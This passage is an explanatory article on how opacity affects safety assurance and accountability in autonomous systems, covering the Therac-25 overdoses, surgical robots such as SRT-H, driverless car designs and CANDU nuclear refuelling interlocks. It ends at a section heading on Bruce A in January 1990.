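# Opacity in safety-critical autonomous systems: assurance, accountability and oversight in robotic surgery, nuclear refuelling and unmanned vehicles

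## What counts as safety-critical, autonomous and opaque

Safety-critical autonomous systems are machines that act without continuous human control in places where a mistake can kill or badly injure someone. They include surgical robots that cut bone, machines that load fuel into a running nuclear reactor, and driverless vehicles. Such a machine is opaque to a person who cannot find out why it does what it does. Opacity makes it harder to show that a machine is safe before anyone relies on it, and to decide who is accountable when it hurts someone. The problem is older than machine learning, and one of its best documented cases dates from the 1980s.

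Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation at the centre was a sheet on the side of the machine, which described this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key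 to proceed, as operators normally did. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the possible overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, failed to reproduce the fault and reportedly told the hospital that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. A month earlier the company had written much the same to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, about another patient's burns. The Tyler centre went back to using the machine on 7 April. Four days later a second patient there received an overdose, again with Malfunction 54 on the screen, and he died within three weeks. Leveson and Turner recount that the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the keystrokes with the operator until they could reproduce the message. If an operator typed a correction to the mode quickly enough, one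 part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new mode while another kept the beam settings of the old one. A different flaw caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. That patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

### Safety, assurance and accountability

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. The label applies to a whole system in its setting and says little about any single piece of software. The Therac-20 contained the same coding error that was involved in the later Therac-25 deaths in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the error only blew fuses, because independent protective circuits kept the beam off. These circuits are interlocks, which are simple devices or pieces of logic that physically prevent an action unless stated conditions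 hold. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and left more of the checking to software. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) draws the general lesson that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system's operating domain is the set of places, weather conditions, patients and tasks it was designed and approved for, and confidence inside that domain does not carry over to conditions outside it. The Therac-25 shows that confidence can exist without assurance. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machine and told hospitals that its safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although the company could not say firmly what had caused the accident. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the staff did not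 suspect the machine when their first patient developed burns because of this figure.

Engineers also use "assurance" in a narrower sense, to mean showing that software meets its written requirements. Leveson thinks this is the wrong target because, in her view, almost all software-related accidents come from faulty requirements rather than faulty code. A driverless car, for example, could meet its specification perfectly and still encounter a situation that nobody had thought to specify.

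Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A party can bear the consequences without explaining the outcome. One of the Therac-25 lawsuits, for example, was settled before the lawyers could question the programmer who had written the software and was best placed to explain it.

### Levels of autonomy

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control, for a whole task or part of one. Some authors define the term more narrowly. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, a 2009 report on a round table of specialists from medicine, transport, defence and other fields, divided machines into four grades: those that people wholly or partly control, such as an ordinary car; those that do what an operator has instructed, such as a programmed lathe; those that perform fixed functions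 with no operator, such as a lift; and autonomous systems, which adapt, learn and make "decisions". The Academy added that there are no sharp boundaries between the grades. The broader definition has the advantage of covering the many machines that act alone but do not learn.

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. At level 0, the robot only follows its user's commands. At level 1, it guides or supports a movement while the person keeps continuous control. At level 2, it carries out a task that the person starts, such as a running suture along a line the surgeon has indicated. At level 3, it draws up strategies and a person picks or approves one. At level 4, it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it needs no human at all, which the paper described as science fiction. The human's job changes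 most plainly between levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon goes from steering the robot to watching it. Cars have a standard for such levels, SAE J3016 from the Society of Automotive Engineers, but *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) found no universal equivalent for surgical robots.

In surgery, for example, the TSolution One plans an operation around a patient's anatomy and then mills the bone of the knee or hip while the surgeon supervises. In driving, a self-parking car takes over one short manoeuvre, while the vehicles that completed the robot races run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, covered long and complex courses with no driver control.

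AECL, the company behind the Therac-25, also designed the CANDU, a reactor that is refuelled while it runs. Arapakota and Xing's *Advanced Control and Operator Interface Systems for CANDU 9 Fuel Handling System* describes a control system with automatic, semi-automatic and manual modes. The system divides each job into sequences and each sequence into steps, which consist of commands and checks on the feedback. In 2006, AECL's web page *Control Centre* described computers as doing most of the fuel handling while the operator "only directs refuelling". The system has a good deal of autonomy but very little opacity, because engineers define the steps in advance. Its safety-related interlocks are in an independent hardwired system, the kind of protection that the Therac-25 lacked.

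Specialists disagree about how autonomous some surgical robots are. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put the TSolution One, which mills bone, at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4. Neither number shows how the work is divided between surgeon and robot. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, identifies separately who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the result. This is more useful to an accident investigator than a single level. For bone milling, the software generates the plan, the surgeon approves it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors.

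Teleoperation differs from autonomy in that a person at a console, in the same room or far away, controls the robot's movements. Most surgical robots in use are teleoperated, including the best known, the da Vinci system, which performs no task automatically. Yang and colleagues would place such a robot at level 0, while Lee and colleagues place it at level 1, the lowest on their scale. Lee and colleagues searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots, of which 42 were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. A teleoperated instrument's movements are usually easy to explain because the surgeon made them, so the harder questions about opacity concern the seven robots above level 1 and their successors.

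Even among those seven, the more autonomous robots were not the ones reported to use machine learning. The FDA summary documents for the three level 3 robots mention no machine learning, although the maker of one advertised it. Machine learning was reported to the FDA for two robots, one at level 2 and one at level 1, and the reported features did modest jobs such as steering the camera or taking measurements. A machine's level of autonomy therefore does not determine how opaque it is.

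### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity in computer simulation also fits these machines well. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that affect what can be learned from it. It is essentially opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. Epistemic opacity therefore depends on both the person and the time. The Tyler fault was opaque to AECL's engineers in March 1986 and much less so in April, after a hospital physicist told them how fast the data had to be typed to trigger it.

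Opacity also has different causes, which need different remedies. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three: companies or governments may keep a system secret, the people who encounter it may lack the training to read it, or the scale and complexity of the method may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it. In principle, disclosure can remedy secrecy and hiring an expert can remedy a lack of training, but neither helps much with the third cause.

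The Therac-25 suffered mainly from the first two. AECL claimed proprietary rights in its software design and told hospitals that it knew of no other accidents, while the clinics, even with good physicists, could not investigate the program themselves. Once outsiders had a description of the code, they could follow its errors. The flaw behind the 1987 accident at Yakima involved a counter that the program raised by one on each pass through its set-up routine. The software checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. Because the counter was a single byte, with a maximum value of 255, it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed "set" at that instant got the full beam with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL repaired the flaw by giving the variable a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

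A learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, seldom contains an error of that sort. An engineer can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to point to one that is wrong. Burrell's third cause of opacity applies here, and the maker cannot remove it by being more open.

In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Héder (2020) argues that designers must settle every decision in advance but cannot foresee what their machine will do in use. He calls this the design-time knowledge gap and attributes it partly to machine learning and partly to the way these machines are built in layers, from hardware up to driving software. A higher layer can steer the whole vehicle into conditions in which a lower one stops working properly, so a mathematical proof about the software holds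 only while everything underneath it works. Heat is a related cause. Processors slow down as they warm up, so a car may classify the same scene better on a cool day than on a hot one.

Héder then considers the machine's body, imagining two driverless cars with identical software, one bright yellow and one pale grey. Pedestrians see the grey car less easily, so it has more accidents, and examining the driving software would not have shown this. Designers also know many things only as probabilities. Braking distance varies with the road surface, and the training data come disproportionately from early buyers and the places where they drive. Finally, he considers other people, since a pedestrian may jump the same way the car swerves, and an attacker may put a sticker on a road sign to fool the car's vision system.

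The list is useful, but it mixes the unpredictability of the world with the opacity of the system. A pedestrian's jump would surprise even a designer who understood every line of the car's software, so it is not evidence about the car's opacity. The two painted cars are a thought experiment, not a finding. More important, safety does not always require prediction. The Therac-20's designers did not need to foresee what students would type, because the protective circuits worked whatever they typed. Héder does establish that designers cannot settle these matters in the design stage and must watch people and machines together. He suggests testing which systems users feel able to predict, but that feeling is weak evidence on its own. The Therac-25 operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

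### Opaque to whom?

A system is always opaque to someone in particular, so it helps to ask who cannot see what. We can answer this for five people around the Therac-25 from the record that Leveson and Turner assembled.

| Person | What they needed to find out | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Whether the machine could overdose a patient | AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors, and its engineers could not reproduce the Tyler fault unaided |
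| Operator | Whether it was safe to press "proceed" | The manual did not explain the numbered codes, and one clinic saw about 40 dose-rate faults on some days |
| Regulator | Whether the repairs would work | AECL had little documentation and no single test plan; an FDA director wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail |
| Investigator | What the machine had done | One clinic's treatment printout was off, another had discarded equipment that might have explained a burn, and the programmer had left AECL |
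| Patient | Why the treatment had burned her | A technician in Marietta, Georgia, told her it was not possible, and her doctors had no satisfactory explanation |

A remedy for opacity that helps one of these people may not help another. A plain warning on the screen would have helped the operator at Tyler, but it would not have helped the FDA assess the quality of the code. Full access to the code would have helped the FDA do that, but an operator treating a patient could not have used it.

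In 2009 the Royal Academy of Engineering asked, if an unmanned vehicle kills someone, "who is responsible for that death?" The Academy's participants held that when a surgical robot has learnt from past use, nobody can attribute its failure to any one person. They said this had already kept adaptive robots out of hospitals, where the surgeon is usually responsible for what goes wrong. They also discussed upcoming European trials of a system in which the surgeon would mark the target and the machine would choose the route to it. They saw great promise in this system but did not know how to verify it or how to assess the rules by which it made decisions.

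The Academy stated the point about learning without arguing for it, and the Therac-25 suggests that it needs a qualification. The machine did not learn, yet it was still hard to assign blame for its accidents. One programmer had written the software over several years, AECL had removed hardware protection, and on the day of the first Tyler accident the video monitor in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Leveson and Turner warn that blaming such accidents on a single software error is misleading and even dangerous. Learning adds the machine's own past use to the factors that can contribute to an accident.

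The Academy's worries can be reduced to two questions. The first is how anyone can know, before any accident, that a machine is safe enough when nobody can fully follow its decisions. The usual answers are tests, proofs and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use). The second is who must explain the harm after an accident and bear its consequences, and what happens if there is a responsibility gap, where nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

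## How surgical robots and driverless vehicles reach their decisions

How hard those questions are to answer depends largely on the machine's controller, which turns sensor readings into movements. Some controllers work in stages, and an engineer can check at each stage what the machine is about to do and why. Others produce almost nothing an engineer can read between the camera image and the resulting movement.

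### Following a plan, tracking an instrument

A robot that mills bone for a knee replacement is one of the easier systems to understand. The surgeon plans the operation on a computer from a CT scan. For the TSolution One, according to *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, the scan slices must be less than 3 mm thick, and the surgeon fits a virtual implant to a model of the patient's bones so that the hip, knee and ankle line up. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes the next steps, in the operating room, for a robot of this type. The surgeon fixes one tracker to the thigh bone and another to the shin bone, then registers landmarks on the bone so that the software can match the leg to the scan. Once the surgeon has confirmed the match, clamps hold the knee rigidly to the robot and a rotating burr removes bone according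 to the plan. The surgeon watches the milling to protect the soft tissue, and can revise the plan during the operation.

If this robot cuts in the wrong place, the possible causes are few: an error in the plan, a poor match between scan and bone, a leg that shifted in its clamps, or an arm that left its path. An engineer can check each against a number or a drawing. *Surgery 4.0* describes the same arrangement in laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence.

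In July 2025 Monogram Technologies completed what it called the first fully autonomous saw-based robotic knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reported that the operation was part of a trial that will cover 102 procedures. *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss*, a 2026 notice from Zimmer Biomet, which was buying Monogram, calls the version in trials both "surgeon-guided" and "fully autonomous". Both descriptions can be accurate if the surgeon decides the plan and the robot makes the cuts alone.

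Moon Surgical's Maestro, a two-armed motorised stand that holds the camera and instruments in keyhole surgery, uses machine learning. Agler (2026), an FDA official, used it as an example of such a device in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. Maestro's ScoPilot feature keeps the camera pointed at an instrument that the surgeon has designated. According to Innolitics' *Machine learning methodology for tool tip identification*, which reproduces part of the FDA record, software finds the coordinates of the instrument's tip in the video and then calculates how the arm must move.

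An engineer can draw the coordinates over the video and see at once whether the software has found the tip. It is much harder to tell why the software placed the tip there, and if smoke or a second instrument causes an error, nothing inside the learned component will identify the cause. Once the tip is located, the remaining steps are geometry. Agler's slides present Maestro alongside Touch Surgery Aide, which uses the same sort of tracking only to mark on the screen where an instrument left the view. A tracking error in Touch Surgery Aide therefore puts a mark in the wrong place, whereas in Maestro it moves the camera.

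### SRT-H

In 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical tested a learned controller on a whole step of gallbladder removal, clipping and then cutting the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The controller ran on a research version of the da Vinci robot. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders tried, none of which had been used in its training. The organs were outside the body, and nobody intervened in the robot's decisions.

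SRT-H has two layers, a high-level policy and a low-level policy. In robotics, a policy is a function that takes in sensor readings and returns an action. Both policies are neural networks trained to imitate what people did in recorded demonstrations. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work together. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest frames from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field. It outputs a task instruction such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines which instruction goes to the low-level policy, which combines it with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists and outputs roughly two seconds of movement.

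The system's abilities depend a good deal on its training data. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published more than 18,000 demonstrations in *ImitateCholec*, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders, totalling about 20 hours and divided into 17 tasks. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded them by teleoperation, and one handled 31 of the 34 organs. About 5,000 are recovery demonstrations, in which the operator started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and corrected it.

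To get many demonstrations from each organ, the operators used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before they closed, making a real cut only in the last repetition. The team then edited the recorded movements so that the scissors appeared to shut completely. SRT-H therefore learned to cut mostly from examples in which nothing was cut. The team also left out about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was abnormal, such as when the artery crossed the duct.

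The recovery demonstrations matter because small risks add up over a long procedure. If a robot performed each of 17 tasks correctly 97% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would finish only about 60% of its operations (0.97 to the power of 17). *SRT-H* (2025), the team's project page, shows three recoveries on video. In the first, the clip applier closes in on both tubes and the high-level policy redirects it to one. In the second, the clip applier overshoots its target, and in the third, the gripper misses the gallbladder. The page also shows a run with red dye in place of blood, a condition the training data did not include.

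The robot still depended on people, pausing for them to load clips and change tools. It took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, although it moved less and its movements were smoother. Eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept. ZME Science noted that dead organs do not bleed or breathe, and that the wrist cameras were too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery.

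SRT-H is easier to follow than its two neural networks might suggest, because an engineer can read the stream of instructions and compare it with the video. When the clip applier drifts towards both tubes, the log records whether the high-level policy raised the flag and which correction it chose, but not why. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy's accuracy was 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the choice among 18 classes of corrective movement. All eight operations still succeeded. One reason may be that a poor correction lasts only until the next cycle, three seconds later. Another may be that several corrections would work in the same situation, while the test counts only one as right.

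Engineers can trace the robot's decision only as far as the low-level policy. An engineer who reads the instruction "cut left tube" knows the goal of the next two seconds but not what will determine where the blades go. That depends on the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can look up "left tube" or "scissors" among them.

### From dead tissue to live animals

In 2022, before SRT-H, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) autonomously performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. STAR relied on markers on the tissue and a sequence of states that engineers had written by hand, so it had more in common with the bone-milling robots than with SRT-H.

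*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) describes a learned policy that cuts live tissue. The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained the policy on these recordings and tested it on four other live rabbits. It completed the operation in three, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument, and controlled the robot for between 15 and 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

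The policy received one endoscope image, a few numbers for the position of each instrument, and the phase of the operation (approach to grasp, lift, approach to cut, or cut). It output a short sequence of movements for both arms and a request for current. A second network was meant to identify the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon supplied the phase by pressing a key. Yee and colleagues therefore call the arrangement shared autonomy.

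In earlier simulations, Yee and colleagues found that a learned controller's prediction error can be a misleading guide to its safety. Such controllers are usually compared by how closely their predicted movements match demonstrations they were not trained on. The team varied how much of a pretrained vision network further training could change. As they freed more of it, the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. The version with the lowest error was the most dangerous in the series. Each version had 16 runs, so the percentages are rough, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

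Developers cannot judge a policy by reading its weights, and its error score can mislead, so they have to watch it act. Some now do this in a simulation that is itself a learned system. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator to predict what the endoscope would show after each movement, ran surgical policies inside it, and used a video classifier to mark each attempt as a success or failure. The scores correlated strongly with results on the real robot for suturing exercises on a pad, and early results for gallbladder surgery were promising. The method requires fewer animals and less robot time, but when a policy fails in simulation, the fault may lie in the policy, the generated video or the classifier, all of which are opaque.

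Not every new surgical robot is autonomous enough to raise these problems. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs, with humanoid robots at the bedside and a surgeon controlling the instruments from a console.

A US government programme aims to develop robots that can operate without that surgeon. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reported that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) awarded contracts to seven teams in August 2026 under its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme. The agency has committed up to $175.3 million over five years. The main target is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to remove a clot from the brain. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions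 and Robotics*, 335,000 Americans a year are eligible for the treatment and 12% of them receive it. The agency's stated goal is robots that perform whole interventions "without direct human input".

Four of the teams are building robots to travel through the blood vessels. According to ARPA-H, Siemens Healthineers will combine physics-based navigation with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a reward signal, and Philips will use imitation learning. Magnendo will steer a guidewire with a magnet, while the University of California, San Diego, is developing a soft robot that extends itself along the vessel. A fifth team, Kitware, will build a public simulator for testing all four. Teams at Stanford and Berkeley are developing tiny untethered or crawling robots, Stanford's for clots and Berkeley's for taking tissue samples and relieving pressure in the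 brain.

At 24 months the teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model, and at 60 months fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. Neither milestone requires an operation on a living patient, so the teams could meet both without producing any evidence from patients. Opacity also matters more in AIR than in the rabbit study, where an expert surgeon stood by, supplied the phase and could take over. AIR is meant for hospitals that have no thrombectomy specialist, where the people in the room would be less able to tell a sound decision from a bad one.

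### Two ways to build a driverless car

Designers of driverless cars have the same choice between a chain of stages and one trained network. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the chain, which engineers usually call a modular pipeline. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. An "understanding" stage works out where the car is, what is around it and how those things are moving. A decision stage chooses a driving strategy, and an action stage operates the brakes, engine and steering. Other engineers divide the middle of the chain into perception (what is there), prediction (where it will go) and planning (what the car should do), with control at the end.

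If a modular driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, an engineer can go through its log stage by stage. If the list of detected objects has no pedestrian in it, the fault is in perception. If the pedestrian is listed but their predicted path stays on the pavement, the fault is in prediction. If the predicted path crosses the road and the car's planned path crosses the pedestrian's, the fault is in the planner. The engineer may well be unable to trace the fault any further than the stage. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that rates part of an image 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network rates it 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. An engineer can use these scores to find when and where the error occurred, but not why.

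An end-to-end system replaces most of the modular pipeline with one network, trained on recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. Advocates argue that a modular pipeline discards information each time one module passes its output to the next. If the object list records only class, position and speed, the planner receives no information about whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can use such a cue without anyone having defined it, but engineers then won't find the cue in the logs.

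Some current driving models also output a written rationale, a sentence or more about the situation and the reason for the manoeuvre.

| Design | What an engineer can inspect | Where the thread breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | Detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path, the commands to brakes and steering | Inside each learned stage, above all perception |
| End-to-end network | Sensor data and the resulting path or command, plus any extra outputs that the designers trained it to give | Between the input and the path |
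| End-to-end network with a written rationale | The same, plus the text | Between the text and the path |

A driving model's written rationale resembles SRT-H's instructions, but it may play a different role in producing the movement. SRT-H's low-level policy takes the instruction as an input, so the instruction helps produce the movement by design. A driving model may generate its text alongside its path, and it is then unclear whether the text gives the real reason for the path.

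### The semantic gap

With conventional safety-critical software, engineers specify what the system must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace the code to tests that would expose a failure. This method depends on the specification. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification used to build it. They find that the gap arises because the surroundings are too varied to describe in full, because the system itself is complex and may change as it learns, and because it takes over decisions that used to rest on human judgement. In their example, a driver who crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle breaks a traffic rule, but other drivers expect it, and a car that stopped instead might be hit from behind.

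In gallbladder surgery, for example, "do not cut the artery" is the wrong safety requirement, because the surgeon has to cut the cystic artery. The requirement is meant to prevent bleeding and the loss of a vessel that other organs need. A more careful version, based on the clipping sequence that Hansen and colleagues describe, would allow the scissors to close on a tube only if it carries three clips, and only between the second and third.

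A programmer could turn that rule into a few lines of code that keep the scissors open unless both conditions hold. Tests could be written directly from the rule to check that the scissors stay open when only two clips are in place, and when three are in place but the blades are above the third. If the robot cut an unclipped artery, an investigator could check those lines to find out whether the rule was wrong, the code departed from the rule, or the clip count was false. The clip count is the weak point, because something has to recognise clips and tubes in a wet, moving image. Today that would probably be a learned component, and an investigator could not read how it reached its count as they could read the rule.

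SRT-H has no such lines. If it avoids cutting an unclipped tube, that is because its demonstrators always clipped first. A tester can still check that the high-level policy never issues "cut left tube" before the third clip is on. But the low-level policy's weights determine whether the blades then close on that tube or on something beside it. These weights also produce the grasping and clipping, and an engineer cannot point to the ones that protect the artery. If the team retrains the network to improve its grasp, those weights may change too, so the team can no longer rely on earlier tests of cutting.

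Another weakness is that the instructions identify the tubes by position. The "left tube" is typically the duct and the "right tube" the artery. This was safe in the experiments because the team had excluded organs in which the two cross. In a patient whose duct and artery cross, the robot could follow its instruction exactly and still cut the wrong tube. A written rule might have made the same assumption, but a reviewer could have found it by reading the rule. In SRT-H the assumption lies in the choice of training organs, so a reviewer would find it only by asking how the team collected the data.

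Specifications have always fallen short of intentions. Burton and colleagues accept this for complex systems in general, and Leveson holds that most software accidents come from faulty requirements. In conventional software, a faulty requirement can at least be compared with the code. Machine learning lets the developer supply examples of good driving or good surgery instead of a full description. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, since someone must now show that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody wrote down.

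They list several ways to narrow the gap in cars. Developers can restrict the car to mapped streets or to stretches of motorway in certain weather, with no overtaking. They can confine machine learning to limited functions and check it with parallel sensors, which adds components and cost. They can keep a driver on watch or have the car stop at the roadside when a situation is unclear. All these measures except the added sensors make the car do less than its designers wanted.

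Simplifying the decision itself can also leave out useful information. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a program that advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 recorded variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and bases its advice on the current state alone. This makes the program easier to explain, but doctors also use the patient's history and what they can see. Because some fluid losses and signs of excess fluid are not recorded electronically, the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

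### What structured outputs restore

Engineers who favour learned controllers reasonably reply that they do not need to read every weight if the system works through stages that people can read. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a camera controller built this way. Its network identifies the phase of the operation, the current step, the action under way, and the instruments and tissues in view. An explicit selection procedure then chooses where to point the camera. The system controlled the view throughout complete operations on live subjects, with better image quality and a lower reported workload than with a human assistant. An engineer who disagrees with a camera movement can ask whether the system misidentified the phase or chose badly from a correct description.

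Dividing a task into readable stages need not reduce performance. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, reports that one platform that divides long suturing tasks into ordered sub-policies succeeded more than half the time where single policies failed. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* credits SRT-H's language interface with making the robot's decisions interpretable. The interface does make the choice of task and the general direction of a correction interpretable, and it lets a person override the robot with a spoken command. But the two seconds of movement that follow each instruction, during which the cutting happens, are not interpretable.

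The rabbit experiment offers the best evidence for the reply, partly because its phase predictor failed. The phase was an explicit quantity, so Yee and colleagues could see the failure and replace the predictor with a surgeon's keypress. If the policy had inferred the phase internally, the same error would have shown up only as bad surgery. Their simulations also indicate that the phase steers the policy. The chosen design completed its approach to the tissue in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when the phase came from a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. Developers of driving models could test a written rationale in the same way, by altering the text and seeing whether the path changes.

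Yee and colleagues also required five readable conditions to be met before the policy could turn on the electric current. The policy's request had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock had to permit the current. The jaws were closed in all 108 logged samples of current under the policy's control. None of the automatic conditions identified the tissue between the jaws, so that judgement remained with the policy and the watching surgeon.

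## Nuclear refuelling and the demand for readable software

Nuclear refuelling machines have depended on readable conditions of this kind for decades. They handle intensely radioactive fuel while the reactor runs at full power. In the 1980s, power companies in Canada and Britain went further and designed reactors whose emergency shutdown would depend on software. Regulators then had to decide whether good test results were enough, or whether people also had to be able to work out exactly what the program would do by reading it.

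### Changing fuel at full power

Most power reactors shut down to refuel. A CANDU reactor uses natural uranium, which can only just sustain a chain reaction, so its operators replace a few fuel bundles at a time while it runs. *The Technology of CANDU On-Power Fueling* (Nakagawa and Mansfield, 1991) describes how this works in the CANDU 6. The core is a grid of horizontal tubes called channels, each holding twelve half-metre bundles end to end. Pressurised heavy water flows past the bundles to carry off the heat. Fuelling machines normally visit about 14 channels a week and replace eight bundles on each visit.

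Two machines refuel the channel, one at each end. Each clamps its snout on to the channel, tests the seal for leaks, and raises the pressure of its own heavy water to match the channel's. The machines then remove the channel's plugs and store them in a rotating magazine. The upstream machine pushes in eight new bundles, two at a time, which makes a column of twenty. The downstream machine takes eight old bundles off the far end, also in pairs, and the remaining twelve move back against the flow to their place in the core. The machines replace the plugs, test them for leaks and let go. The downstream machine then carries the spent fuel to a port that leads to a storage pool.

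During these steps the machine is part of the reactor. Its walls hold the same pressure as the channel, so a broken hose or seal lets coolant escape into the building. Once the machine has detached, it must keep the spent fuel cool by itself.

A computer runs the refuelling sequence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's IAEA Bulletin (1985) listed fuelling machine control among the jobs computers did in CANDU stations. Devices called separators detect where one bundle ends and the next begins, signal the computer to stop the ram that moves the fuel, and hold back the rest of the column.

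The interlocks guard against the most dangerous mistakes, such as releasing a channel that is open and under pressure. A mechanical lock on the snout prevents this. The channel's own pressure works the lock, so it does not depend on the computer. Each closing plug has a safety lock that stops the machine from releasing it by accident. Canadian standards also require interlocks that stop the machine's supports from moving in a way that would overstress the joint with the channel.

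An interlock protects only under the conditions its designers chose. Staff at one reactor had shut it down and depressurised a channel for maintenance. Because the snout lock works by pressure, it did not stop a refuelling machine from backing away from the channel while the plug was out, and some heavy water spilled. At an early CANDU reactor in Karachi, a refuelling machine sheared a fuel bundle inside itself, and engineers then fitted better position sensors and a lock on the magazine.

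Nakagawa and Mansfield counted about 250 reactor-years of CANDU operation by 1990 and reported no refuelling accident that had endangered the public. Incidents inside the stations were more serious. The worst spill released about 92 tonnes of heavy water, all of which the operators recovered. One spent bundle fell from an open snout to the floor, where it overheated and its casing failed. Some maintenance workers received radiation doses above the legal limits. The report came from AECL, which had designed the reactor and was developing a new model, so its general verdict deserves some caution. Its list of mishaps is easier to trust, because AECL had little to gain by inventing them.

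To refuel Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a charge machine travels across the top of the reactor, seals itself to a standpipe and exchanges the fuel through it. The standpipes pass through the top of the pressure vessel, so here too a badly timed movement can strain the pressure boundary. An Irish minister described such a case at Dungeness A in Kent to parliament (Oireachtas, 1995). Nuclear Electric had shut down Reactor 2 on 6 September 1995 to check a standpipe that the fuelling machine had accidentally stressed. The British regulator was satisfied with how the company had acted once it discovered the problem.

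### Bruce A, January 1990

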